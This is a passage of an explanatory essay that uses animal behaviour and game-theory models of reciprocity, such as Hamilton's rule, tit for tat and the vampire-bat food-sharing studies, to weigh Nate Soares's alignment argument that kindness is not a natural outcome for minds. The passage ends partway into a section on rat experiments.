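# Kindness across social animals as evidence on how natural niceness is

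## Why look at other animals to learn how natural kindness is?

Many organisms help one another. Some birds feed chicks that belong to other parents, some bats share their meals, rats will open a trap that holds another rat, and many bacteria release substances that their neighbours can use. Biologists since Darwin have studied such behaviour mainly to explain how natural selection could favour an animal that spends effort on another's survival. Psychologists later asked whether the helper cares. Both lines of work bear on how natural kindness is. Kindness here means giving another's welfare or wishes some weight for their own sake, including when the other is weak and cannot help in return. It may tend to arise wherever creatures live among one another, or it may need special circumstances that our ancestors happened to meet.

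People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the question because they want to know what a mind quite unlike ours would care about. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, rejects one argument that kindness might commonly arise. On this view, a young mind grows up among agents with their own desires, and does well when it plays nicely with them and badly when it crosses them. There may not be many ways to succeed in such a world, and one common way may be to adopt kindness, compassion and respect for others' wishes as core goals, much as humans do.

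Soares gives some evidence for this view. No simple change to human psychology would make people much more successful at reproducing, and sociopaths have not taken over the population. People can often spot cheats. They can also spot someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about the other party, and that person does worse as a result. Soares loosely associates the view with Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory, an account of how a mind's values form from the rewards it receives while learning.

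He thinks the view is wrong, for four reasons. First, kindness was useful to our ancestors, presumably because it helped them form alliances and win trust, but a mind can get those benefits in other ways, such as by building up a record of honesty or being easy for others to read. Second, the details of human kindness depend on our ancestral environment and our kind of brain, and a mind that filled in the details differently would probably end up with something we would not recognise as nice. Third, empathy in particular seems to rest on a quirk. People plausibly model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. Fourth, whatever kindness a mind starts with may not survive reflection, because a mind trying to remove its inner conflicts could decide that kindness was only ever a tool and replace it with another.

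One reader, commenting on Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* at the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI safe), thought "Niceness is contingent" would be a better title, because nice values "occur often and reliably in nature, and so they are natural". The reader offered this as a side point, but it is a factual claim about animals that biology can check. It contradicts Soares less directly than it first appears to, because a trait can occur often and reliably in nature, as venom does, without animals in general tending towards it. To judge how natural niceness is, we need to know which species have it and what those species have in common.

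Wentworth also replied, taking a more guarded position than the one Soares had partly credited to him. He guessed that many kinds of mind would be more likely to arrive at niceness and cooperation than at human values as a whole, but he granted that these ideas might be specific to a world of mostly human minds, and he called the question empirical. Another commenter pointed to the word "presumably" in Soares's account of how kindness benefited our ancestors, and asked for experiments instead of more argument.

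Soares remarks, in discussing machines, that someone whose only examples of minds are human will easily imagine that all minds work alike. That could also be a reason to look at animals. The evidence from sociopaths has this weakness, since all of it comes from one species. Studies of other species can show whether animals get trust and alliances without kindness, whether the details of kindness differ between species, and whether it appears in brains with a different layout from ours. They can show much less about reflection, because as far as anyone knows, no other animal reflects on its values and revises them.

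### Two hypotheses

Setting the AI aside, the disagreement is between two hypotheses. The repeated-interaction hypothesis is that kindness tends to arise in any agents that deal with each other repeatedly. The specific-pressures hypothesis is that kindness arises only under particular conditions of biological evolution. The conditions usually proposed are kinship, shared care of the young and dependence on one another for survival.

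Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky briefly make the specific-pressures case in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it plausibly important that humans evolved in tribal groups, with limited ability to deceive one another or keep track of who was related to whom. Presumably, ancestors who could not tell who was a cousin would do well with a rough rule, such as caring about whoever lived nearby, which would also lead them to care about people who were not cousins. Likewise, ancestors who could not fake concern convincingly would find it easier to win trust by actually caring. A species that was better at recognizing kin or at deception might not have become kind in the same way.

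If the repeated-interaction hypothesis is right, kindness should turn up in most species whose members live long and meet the same individuals day after day, whatever their family structure. It should extend to unrelated companions as well as kin, and it should appear in lineages with very different brains. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2013) points out in *Notes to Biological Altruism* that reciprocal altruism, in which animals help those that help them, may evolve even without individual recognition if each animal deals with only one or a few others in its whole life. The hypothesis is about caring, though, and a theory of why animals trade favours does not yet explain why any of them would care what happens to a partner who can no longer return them.

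If the specific-pressures hypothesis is right, species that raise their young together, or whose members cannot survive alone, should show kindness, while closely related species that are just as sociable but meet neither condition should show little. Kindness should also tend to be limited to the family or group within which the condition holds.

Many cases fit both hypotheses. For example, a species that lives in stable family groups and raises its young in common should be kind under either one, so finding kindness there doesn't help us choose between them. The informative species are those whose members meet repeatedly but are not close kin, do not share the care of young and do not depend on one another much. These species are hard to find because animals that stay together are often relatives, so a naturalist who sees kindness in a stable group is usually looking at several possible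 causes at once. Someone could also reasonably hold a view between the two hypotheses, that kindness needs repeated dealings and something else.

### Kindness, prosocial behaviour and altruism

Philosophers and scientists have long argued about whether anyone is ever truly altruistic. In *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) trace part of the disagreement to different uses of the word. The question is even harder to settle for animals, because we can't ask them why they acted as they did.

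Kindness, as defined above, depends on motive, since the helper must give weight to how things go for the other. Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action that benefits another with little or no loss to the actor, whatever the motive. A monkey that picks a lever that feeds both itself and its neighbour, over one that feeds only itself, behaves prosocially, whether it acts out of goodwill, out of habit or because it likes to eat in company. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises the recipient's. Okasha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Biological Altruism*, measures both the loss and the gain in expected number of offspring and notes that biological altruism, unlike altruism in everyday speech, requires no conscious intention to help.

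A worker honeybee's sting shows how different biological altruism can be from kindness. The stinger has barbs, so it lodges in elastic skin and tears out of the abdomen when the bee pulls away. Stinging a vertebrate inevitably kills the bee, according to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* (2025), a review of how colonies fight off intruders. *Appetite for self-destruction* (2014), a paper on suicidal defence in bees, explains that losing the stinger increases the delivery of venom and releases an alarm scent, and that the severed apparatus can keep pulsating long after the bee has left it behind.

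The colony gains a good deal from this, because its nest holds the brood, the breeding individuals and the food stores. Workers typically have no offspring of their own, so their genes reach the next generation mainly through relatives in that nest. Selection will therefore favour a suicidal defence when it helps those relatives more than a defence the worker could survive. Hamilton's rule makes the condition exact, as an inequality between the worker's lost reproduction and the relatives' gain, weighted by relatedness. Most of a worker's reproductive sacrifice comes from being a worker at all, and a fatal sting takes away only the few offspring it might still have had.

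The bee attacks mostly in response to a smell. The alarm scent is a blend of more than 40 compounds, and *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* (2021) describes how its main component, isoamyl acetate, can trigger most of the defensive response by itself. Bees respond less when the scent is too concentrated, when the group around them is larger and when they smell food. *Geosmin suppresses defensive behaviour and elicits unusual neural responses in honey bees* (2023) adds geosmin to that list, and suggests that such cues may indicate that other bees are already dealing with the threat, or that this is the wrong time to fight. Most guards hold back in any case. When the entomologists Arechavaleta-Velasco and Hunt simulated an attack on a colony, fewer than 3% of the guards stung.

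The bee's behaviour is finely adjusted, and none of this requires her to be aware of her sisters' welfare, let alone value it. A chemical trigger does not prove that she feels nothing, since smells and hormones influence people too. But even her complete sacrifice is not, by itself, a reason to call her kind.

Kindness can also occur without biological altruism. A parent that risks its life for its young raises its own total reproduction on average, which is why parental defence is so common. Biologists therefore do not count it as altruism, but the parent may still care about its young as much as any creature cares about anything.

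### Why helping evolved, and what moves the helper now

Biologists distinguish why a behaviour evolved from what moves an animal to do it now, two questions that people tend to mix up when they talk about motives. "Ultimate" explanations describe how the behaviour affected the reproduction of the animal's ancestors. "Proximate" explanations describe the workings of its nervous system, including what it perceives, feels and wants when it acts.

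Soares relies on the same distinction. He holds that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children than less kind siblings did. But in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he argues that people do not aim to spread their genes, and regularly trade that off against other things they value. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend is acting out of concern for the friend, even if the habit may have helped some distant ancestor have more grandchildren.

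Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, seeing that an animal's behaviour benefits another and assuming that the animal intended the benefit. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so several motives can serve the same function about equally well. An animal may give up food because the begging is a nuisance, because a stronger neighbour might otherwise attack, because it expects a return, or because it wants the other to eat. Only the last motive is kind, and an observer cannot identify it just by watching the animal give up food. Experimenters try to separate the motives by changing one circumstance at a time, for example by removing the threat and seeing whether the sharing continues.

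A commenter who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory used a version of this distinction against Soares. The commenter argued that the accidents of our ancestry matter only through the design of mind they left behind, so anyone who understood that design could reproduce human niceness without repeating the history. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the evolutionary question, because natural selection has no finished design to copy and can produce kindness only through whatever happens to help genes spread.

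### One origin or several

If chimpanzees and humans both comfort companions in distress, that could be one piece of evidence about how readily kindness evolves or two, depending on whether they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Similarity inherited from a common ancestor is called homology, and similarity that evolved separately is called convergence, as *What is Homology?* from the US National Center for Science Education explains. The bones in a bat's wing have the same arrangement as those in a human hand and arm because bats and humans inherited it from a common ancestor. Bird and bat wings are a case of convergence, since flight evolved separately in the two lineages, and the wings are built differently. According to Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs*, the whole forearm supports a bird's wing, while a bat's main flight membrane stretches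 across the second to fifth fingers.

If comforting in chimpanzees and humans goes back to a shared ancestor, selection produced it once, and adding bonobos to the list would not raise the count. Separate origins are worth much more, because each is something like a fresh run of the experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that evolution, rerun on primates, would reliably produce kindness and true friendship a second time. Nobody can rerun it. But the ancestors of birds and the ancestors of mammals parted more than 300 million years ago, and a kind bird would be about as close to a second run as nature offers among animals with backbones. (Yudkowsky and Soares have also argued with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over a related question, whether intelligent aliens would be kind.)

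Wings also show why it is hard to count independent origins. Birds and bats inherited their forelimbs from a common flightless ancestor, which makes the limbs homologous, but the two groups evolved wings separately, which makes the wings convergent. Helping might likewise have evolved separately in a bird and a mammal but still rely on hormones and brain circuits that both inherited, in which case the two origins would not be fully independent. Comparisons with bees have less of this problem, but they raise the question of motive again. Suicidal defence has evolved several times among social insects, and some ants burst their own body walls to release chemicals at an attacker. These repeated origins of extreme biological altruism don't show how often evolution has produced animals that care about others.

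Every case of animal helping raises three questions. Does the recipient end up better off than it would have without the helper? Is the helper responding to a smell, a nuisance, the prospect of a return, or the other animal's need? And did the behaviour evolve independently, or did the species inherit it from an ancestor it shares with other species that help?

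## What does theory predict when the same individuals meet again and again?

An animal that gives up food or safety for another will, all else equal, leave fewer offspring than a neighbour that accepts help and gives none, so natural selection should eliminate helpers. Biologists know several ways helping can evolve anyway, each under its own condition. To compare them, suppose that every act of help reduces the helper's reproduction by 1 unit (c = 1) and increases the recipient's by 5 (b = 5). The units can be tiny, since only the ratio of b to c matters.

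### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. This condition, known as Hamilton's rule, helps explain the honeybee's fatal sting. A gene for helping loses copies when the helper has fewer offspring, and gains copies when the recipient, who may carry the same gene, has more. If b is 5 and c is 1, helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the helper's genes, well above the cost. Helping a first cousin (r = 1/8) is worth only 0.625, so selection doesn't favour it. J. B. S. Haldane had earlier joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb equals c if the rescuer is sure to drown.

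Hamilton's rule can favor helping a relative even if the two meet only once and the recipient, such as an infant, can't return the help. But relatedness (r) is zero for an unrelated companion, so no benefit to the recipient is large enough to satisfy the rule. If repeated meetings produce kindness by themselves, they must do so through something other than kinship.

### Returning favours

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that an animal can gain by helping an unrelated partner if the partner later helps in return, provided that animals stop helping those who cheat. The simplest model of this is the repeated donation game, in which two players each decide, round after round, whether to help the other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give its payoffs in terms of b and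 c. With b = 5 and c = 1, one player receives the following in each round:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, refusing leaves a player better off by 1. So in a single round both should refuse and get nothing, although each would have got 4 if both had helped. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of situations in which two parties both do worse because each looks after itself. Game theorists call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection".

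Now suppose that after every round there is a chance w that the same two players will meet for another. They will play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is 10 rounds if w = 0.9. "Tit for tat" is the strategy of helping in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time, so each expects to earn (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player who always defects takes b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and gets nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a constant defector therefore does worse than everyone else when

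(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, so wb > c, or w > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, w has to be more than 0.2. At w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player among its own kind expects 40 and the defector only 5. At w = 0.1, the tit-for-tat player expects about 4.4, and defection wins. A cheat who refuses and helps in alternate rounds also loses to tit for tat when w > c/b.

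The inequality wb > c has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again, w, in place of relatedness. (Trivers credited a similar result to Hamilton.) It is the mathematical core of the repeated-interaction hypothesis, and it isn't hard to satisfy. If the benefit b is five times the cost c, w only has to exceed one in five, and animals that live in the same small group for years will often have a much better chance than that of meeting again.

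*The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), by Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, made tit for tat famous. Axelrod had invited researchers to submit strategies for two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that reciprocity might explain a wide range of partnerships, from cleaner fish and their clients to birds in neighbouring territories.

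Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, concluded that both papers showed less about animals than their influence suggests. Axelrod and Hamilton gave no specific evidence that any of these species play tit for tat, and proposed no decisive experiment. Trivers discussed cleaner fish and birds' warning calls, but neither is reciprocity in the strict sense. In strict reciprocity, each partner could gain immediately by cheating, but the threat of losing the other's help prevents it. Leimar and McNamara also doubt that many ordinary interactions between animals resemble the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

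### Other ways for help to pay

Sometimes the helper gains from the act itself. A bird that joins a flock lowers both its own and its neighbours' risk of being caught by a predator. If the act brings the actor a direct gain d and a loss c, selection favours it when d > c. A bird that loses 1 in feeding time and gains 1.5 in safety should join the flock whether its neighbours gain 5 or nothing. Biologists call the neighbours' gain a by-product benefit. A bird can't cheat by withholding it, because it would have to leave the flock to do so.

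An animal or plant may also give something up to increase the by-products it receives. Some plants offer food to ants, which drive off the plant's enemies while foraging. The biologist Richard Connor named this pseudo-reciprocity. The plant gains if the protection is worth more to it than the food, and it has little need to police the ants, since they are doing what suits them anyway. Trivers's cleaner fish may be another example, since a grouper that refrains from eating its cleaner can return to the same one later.

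With partner choice, the penalty for cheating is instead that the partner leaves. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein compared such situations to markets, in which traders choose among competing offers. Suppose a helper keeps its partner and gains 4 a round, while a cheat gains 5 once and then has to search k rounds for a new victim. The cheat averages 5/(1 + k) per round, which is less than 4 when k is more than 0.25. In general, helping yields more than cheating when k(b − c) > c.

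If new victims are always available, k is close to zero and cheating does better than helping. In the models that Leimar and McNamara review, the freedom to switch partners can likewise make cheating more effective, because a cheat can exploit one partner after another, unless animals are good at detecting cheats or switching has drawbacks. A reputation also makes new victims harder to find. In the simplest model, where helpers refuse anyone they know to be a cheat, helping does better than cheating if the chance of knowing another's record is greater than c/b, which is again 0.2.

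Finally, an animal may need its companion alive, which is called fitness interdependence. Suppose two unrelated animals keep watch for each other, so that each would lose some of its own expected offspring if the other died. Let the stake s be the change in the helper's expected reproduction for each unit of change in the partner's. Helping then benefits the helper when sb > c. A helper with a stake of 0.3 gains 1.5 for the 1 it gives up, while one with a stake of 0.1 gains only 0.5 and should keep its food. The partner doesn't have to remember the favour or intend to return it, because the helper benefits as long as the partner stays alive and carries on as before.

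An animal's stake in another enters the sum just as relatedness does, but it can change quickly. It shrinks as a group grows and each member matters less to the rest. It turns negative when two animals compete for one nest site, and selection can then favour harming the other. Two animals may meet every day for years and have almost no stake in each other. If generosity depends on interdependence, comparisons across species should show more of it where animals need one another, not simply where they meet often.

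### Why repeated meetings are not enough

When w is greater than 0.2, reciprocity can resist defectors once most of the population practises it. But it is hard to start, because a lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 in the first round with each partner and never gets anything back, while the defectors get 0 from one another. Constant defection is therefore stable too, even if w is 0.99. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports the same for artificial agents that learn by trial and error instead of evolving.

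The barrier may be low. At w = 0.9 and with random pairing, tit for tat spreads once it exceeds 1/36 of the population, or about 3%. Reciprocators who mostly meet one another, perhaps because they are relatives, could easily pass that point. But there must first be some reciprocators, and kinship doesn't guarantee that. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* started ten simulated populations with individuals who helped everyone, as kin selection might have left them, and then removed the relatedness. Over 1,000 generations, helping collapsed in all ten populations before selective helping could evolve.

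Mistakes cause trouble even after reciprocity is common. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally fails to help, the partner refuses in the next round while the first player goes back to helping, and the two then take turns refusing. Each averages 2 a round instead of 4 until another mistake changes the pattern. A more generous version of tit for tat sometimes helps a partner who has just refused. With these numbers, it can do so up to 80% of the time. At that rate a constant defector would average 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as mutual helpers, so any more forgiveness would make defection profitable. Another strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if the partner helped and changes it otherwise. After a mistake, two such players both refuse once and then both return to helping. According to Hilbe and colleagues, this strategy is stable when b is more than twice c.

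Too much forgiveness is also a danger. In a population where everyone plays tit for tat, individuals who help unconditionally do equally well, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. The most optimistic recent result on this problem comes from *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak 2026), which simulated populations whose members play repeated games in pairs, tend to copy whoever does better, and occasionally switch to a random strategy. With 100 individuals and rare switching, payoffs stayed low in many games, especially in donation games. With 1,000 individuals and a 1% chance of switching at each update, nearly everyone cooperated. Larger populations can hold a more varied mix of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards helping everyone. Cooperation stayed high even when the cost of helping was 99.7%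 of the benefit.

This supports the repeated-interaction hypothesis, at least as an account of behaviour. But the simulations depend on certain settings. Most of the games never end, and the process works much less well unless the random new strategies lean towards almost always or almost never helping in a given situation. A 1% switching rate also seems more plausible for animals that learn or imitate than for genetic mutation. Nowak still describes cooperation as "never fully stable". Cooperation is also harder to explain when both players can foresee the last round. Neither has a reason to help in that round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Leimar and McNamara note that cooperation can still evolve in games of fixed length if players vary enough in their strategies.

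Cooperation can also be very unequal. According to the folk theorem, repetition makes a huge range of outcomes possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a general version for players who are patient enough, which here means that w is close to 1. In the donation game, any feasible split that gives both players more than 0 can be an equilibrium, an arrangement from which neither player gains by departing alone. For example, one player might help in every round and the other in every second round. The first then averages 1.5 per round and the second 4.5, and both keep to the arrangement if any departure would end all help for good. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that one player gets more than the other in most of the equilibria.

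In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can force such a split single-handedly. One such extortioner never helps after a refusal and helps half the time after the partner has helped. With b = 5 and c = 1, this strategy guarantees the extortioner three times the partner's average payoff, whatever the partner does. The partner's best reply is to help in every round, since helping lowers its payoff by 1 but raises the chance of help in the next round from zero to one half, which is worth 2.5. The partner then averages 1.5 a round and the extortioner 4.5. An onlooker would see two animals that keep helping each other and might take them for friends.

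Extortion does poorly in most evolving populations. As extortioners spread, they meet one another more often, and neither gains anything when they do. Hilbe and colleagues found that selection did not favour extortion once their simulated populations had more than about ten members, although extortioners could help to break up a population of constant defectors, allowing more cooperative strategies to spread. Stewart and Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), likewise found that extortion succeeded only in very small populations, and that evolving populations spent a disproportionate share of their time near generous strategies.

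Extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to whatever the hosts did, and the slower-changing hosts came to extort them, taking more than 90% of the gains on average in one simulation. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar result for people playing against computer programs with fixed strategies. When the game was long and people knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. Once people had learned how to play, they helped the two programs about equally often.

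Differences in power can end cooperation as well as skew it. Suppose a strong animal can give a weak one 5 by giving up 1, but the weak one can only give back 0.5. The strong animal's condition for cooperating is now w × 0.5 > 1, which no number of future meetings can satisfy because w is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

Large groups pose a different problem, which did not arise among Nowak's 1,000 individuals because they played in pairs. When help goes to the whole group at once, as when animals jointly defend a territory, a member who stops helping in order to punish a cheat also punishes everyone else. If each member helps only when all the others helped last time, one slip makes the others stop helping. When each member has a 1% chance of slipping up in any round, a pair gets through a round without a slip 98% of the time, but a group of 50 does so only about 61% of the time. Reciprocity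 looks much more promising as an explanation of friendships between pairs than of goodwill towards a whole group.

### From payoff to motive

These results all concern what an animal does and what it gains. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a paper on reindeer that suckle one another's calves, separates the benefits that let cooperation evolve from the decision rules that animals follow, such as "help someone who previously helped you". An animal could follow that rule by reflex, from habit, because it has come to like a companion whose presence has usually meant food and safety, or, like some people, because it keeps track of favours. At w = 0.9, all of these animals would earn the same 40 from a steady partner. Their behaviour could differ if the partner broke a leg and could never help again. The animal that kept track of favours would stop helping at once, while the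 one that liked its companion might carry on.

Trivers thought that in humans, emotions do much to sustain reciprocity. Sympathy moves people to help those in serious need, when a given effort does the most good. Gratitude makes people want to repay a favour, especially one that was valuable to them and a sacrifice for the giver. Guilt leads someone who has cheated to make amends before the other party ends the relationship, and moral anger discourages cheats from trying again. On this account the feelings are real, and a grateful person need not be calculating anything. Reciprocity could therefore have produced kindness in at least one species. But Trivers was explaining emotions we already know people have, and the condition w > c/b does not imply that other reciprocators will have them too.

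Partner choice may give a stronger reason to expect caring. Someone who helps only when it benefits them will let a partner down when cheating is safe, so it makes sense to prefer partners who care, if they can be recognised. Soares holds that a record of honesty could earn the same trust. We can't settle this with the mathematical models, because the choosers in them respond only to behaviour.

Kindness, however, includes giving weight to those who are weak and cannot repay. If an unrelated animal can never help or harm the helper, none of the conditions is met, however often the two meet. Relatedness is zero, and the helper has no stake in the other animal. Even if they are certain to meet again, the helper can expect no favour in return and no retaliation, and it loses nothing by leaving. Helping might impress onlookers, but then the return comes from them and ends when they stop watching.

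Selection could still produce care for an animal that gives nothing back, as a side effect of a rule that benefits the helper when applied to others. Leimar and McNamara argue that animals in a complicated world probably follow simple rules that do reasonably well overall. Take the rule "help whoever is in trouble nearby", where some neighbours are full siblings and the rest are unrelated animals that never return help. Suppose the helper loses 1 unit of genetic success each time it helps, and gains 2.5 when the recipient is a sibling. Selection then favours the rule as long as more than 40% of recipients are siblings, so up to 60% of the help could go to animals that will never return it. But a helper that could recognise its siblings would do better by helping only them, and selection would then favour that narrower rule.

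## How often do animals return favours?

Biologists who have reviewed the evidence disagree. Peter Hammerstein in 2003, Jeffrey Stevens and Marc Hauser in 2004, and Tim Clutton-Brock in 2009 all doubted that reciprocity matters much outside our own species. By 2014, most reviews called it very rare or absent in other animals. Carter (2014) disagreed in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, citing evidence from fungi, plants, fish, birds, rats and primates. In *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) report some evidence of reciprocal exchange in over 160 species, a figure they take from a 2016 paper by Michael Taborsky and colleagues.

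Carter thinks the two sides disagree more about words than about what animals do. Trivers's original idea was broad, but after Axelrod's tournaments many researchers looked for tit for tat, and their definitions narrowed. Stevens and Hauser, for example, argued that a reciprocator may need to tell numbers apart, estimate time, wait for a reward and recall reputations. Few animals can do all of that, but people seldom do it either when they return a favour, and nobody concludes that people don't reciprocate. Other researchers looked only for quick responses to a single partner, which leaves out an animal that drifts towards more helpful companions. Some wanted proof that helping temporarily lowers the helper's lifetime reproduction, which Carter calls a paradox.

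The choice of experiment also affects whether animals appear to reciprocate. Blue jays did not learn to cooperate in an apparatus that gave out food according to the prisoner's dilemma, and sceptics took this as a sign that reciprocity is beyond most animals. Carter replies that the apparatus had none of the cues a jay would meet in nature, and that evolved abilities can be very specific. Some birds that store food remember thousands of hiding places for months, though their performance on general memory tests would not suggest it.

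The sceptics still reasonably worry that a loose definition will count any mutual benefit as a returned favour. This worry arises in the dispute over pied flycatchers, small songbirds that gather to harass, or "mob", an owl that comes near a nest. *The use of the terms “reciprocity” and “reciprocal altruism” in biology* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers showed an owl to one pair while holding a second pair captive, so that only a third pair could come to help. Later they showed owls to both neighbouring pairs at once. In 30 of 32 trials, the first pair joined the neighbours that had helped them. When only the neighbours that had been held captive faced an owl, the first pair stayed away in 8 of 9 cases.

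Leimar and McNamara doubt that this is reciprocity. Birds of other species often join a mob. Birds that join late face less danger than those that start it, and they benefit if the owl leaves the area. These are good reasons for a flycatcher to mob owls, but they don't readily explain why it would help the neighbour that had helped it rather than the one that hadn't.

### Four ways to return a favour

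Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, try to move past the dispute by asking what happens inside an animal when it returns a favour. They count any exchange as reciprocal if each side's help depends on the other's, and distinguish four mechanisms that could produce it.

In hard-wired reciprocity, receiving help triggers an immediate, fixed response. Schweinfurth and Call's example is the trade between plants and the fungi that live on their roots, which involves no memory or thought. In attitudinal reciprocity, an animal's latest encounter leaves it with a good or bad impression, and it acts on that impression next time. It needn't remember how much help it got. In emotion-based reciprocity, many good experiences with a companion build up into a bond, and the animal helps those it is bonded to. Help may then balance out over months or years, although neither animal keeps track.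 In calculated reciprocity, the animal remembers how much each partner has given and works out what it owes. Schweinfurth and Call know of no convincing case of this outside humans except one pair of orangutans.

The claim that "reciprocity is nearly absent" is about right if it means calculated reciprocity. The other three mechanisms require much less of an animal. Schweinfurth and Call point out that almost every species tested can learn to associate an individual with a reward.

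Animals can also differ in whom they repay. In direct reciprocity, an animal helps the individual that helped it. In generalised reciprocity, an animal that has received help becomes more likely to help any other animal, so it doesn't have to recognise or remember its helper.

A record of two animals helping each other equally is not enough to establish that they are returning favours. They may be sisters, or they may spend a lot of time together, which gives each more chances to help the other. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe this sort of symmetry as a by-product of other features of a relationship, without requiring sophisticated psychology. A hungry animal may also pester its companions until they share food. And a helper may benefit from its partner's good health even if the partner never helps in return.

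### Vampire bats

A common vampire bat dies within two or three days without blood. Bats that have fed often regurgitate some of their meal for a roost-mate that hasn't. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson reported from observations in the wild that bats tended to feed those that fed them, and the species has been a textbook example of returning favours ever since. But roost-mates are often related and always near each other, so kinship or proximity could also explain the pattern.

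Gerald Carter and Wilkinson later tested the pattern in captivity. They removed one bat at a time from its colony, kept it from feeding for a day, put it back, and recorded who fed it. According to Schweinfurth and Call, the hungry bats got blood mostly from companions they had fed before, and past donations predicted new ones better than relatedness did. Carter and Wilkinson also found that donors started these feedings more often than the hungry bats did, which is hard to explain if donors were giving in to harassment.

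The bats did not match the amounts they gave to the amounts they received. They also traded grooming for food, and their exchanges balanced only over long periods. Schweinfurth and Call therefore think that emotion-based reciprocity best explains the bats' behaviour. Bats form bonds that can last more than ten years, and their food-sharing network closely follows those bonds. The amounts they donate also correlate with their levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding in many mammals.

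*Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (Carter, Farine and colleagues, 2020) examined how unrelated bats begin to share food. The researchers caught adult females at two distant sites in Panama, 19 at one and 8 at the other, and introduced them to each other. Some strangers met in isolated pairs and others in groups of four, and later all lived in one large group with some younger captive-born bats. Over 15 months the researchers ran 638 fasting trials.

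Vampire bats that were strangers groomed each other long before they shared blood. Grooming takes only time, whereas donating blood means giving up food. In pairs that went on to share food, the future recipient groomed the future donor more and more often until the first donation, and then the rate levelled off. In pairs that never shared, grooming stayed low. Carter and colleagues interpret this as "raising the stakes", in which an animal tests a partner with small favours before risking a large one.

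Donations also ran in both directions more often than chance would predict. Among the former strangers, 13 pairs fed each other, while random giving would have produced about 5. Kinship can't explain this, since the bats came from different places and relatedness had no detectable effect. Proximity doesn't seem to explain it either. The link between grooming and feeding was stronger when the researchers shut strangers up together in a small cage. If bats groomed and fed whoever was near, the link should have been weaker there, because every bat was near. The results also don't fit the idea that bats choose partners that resemble them, which would make helping look mutual by coincidence. New partnerships should then have formed faster where bats had more partners to choose from, but they formed more slowly.

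The results give less support to the idea that living together is enough to make animals generous. Over 424 days, only 10.8% of the 996 pairs that could have started sharing food did so, although 51.9% of potential pairs began grooming. In the large group, the unfamiliar adults that did share took 232 days on average to make their first donation. Two strangers with no familiar companions began sharing much sooner. Bats seem to invest heavily in a few partners, and to do so more readily when they have no others.

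Vampire bats may also have a stake in their partners' survival. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) used proximity sensors to track 50 wild females, 23 of which had spent the previous 21 months in captivity. Bonded bats left the roost separately but often met again far from it, and histories of grooming and food sharing predicted these meetings even after allowing for kinship. It isn't clear what a bat gains from these meetings, and foraging bats were sometimes friendly and sometimes quarrelled. But if frequent roost-mates depend on one another for food and compete with bats from elsewhere, each has a reason to keep the others alive whether or not it expects favours in return. The bats therefore fit both the repeated-interaction hypothesis, because they are unrelated companions that meet every day, and the specific-pressures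 hypothesis, because they starve after three days without food.

### Norway rats

In experiments with rats, researchers can control who helps whom. Usually, a wire mesh divides a cage in two. One rat can pull a stick that brings an oat flake within reach of the other rat, but gets nothing for itself.

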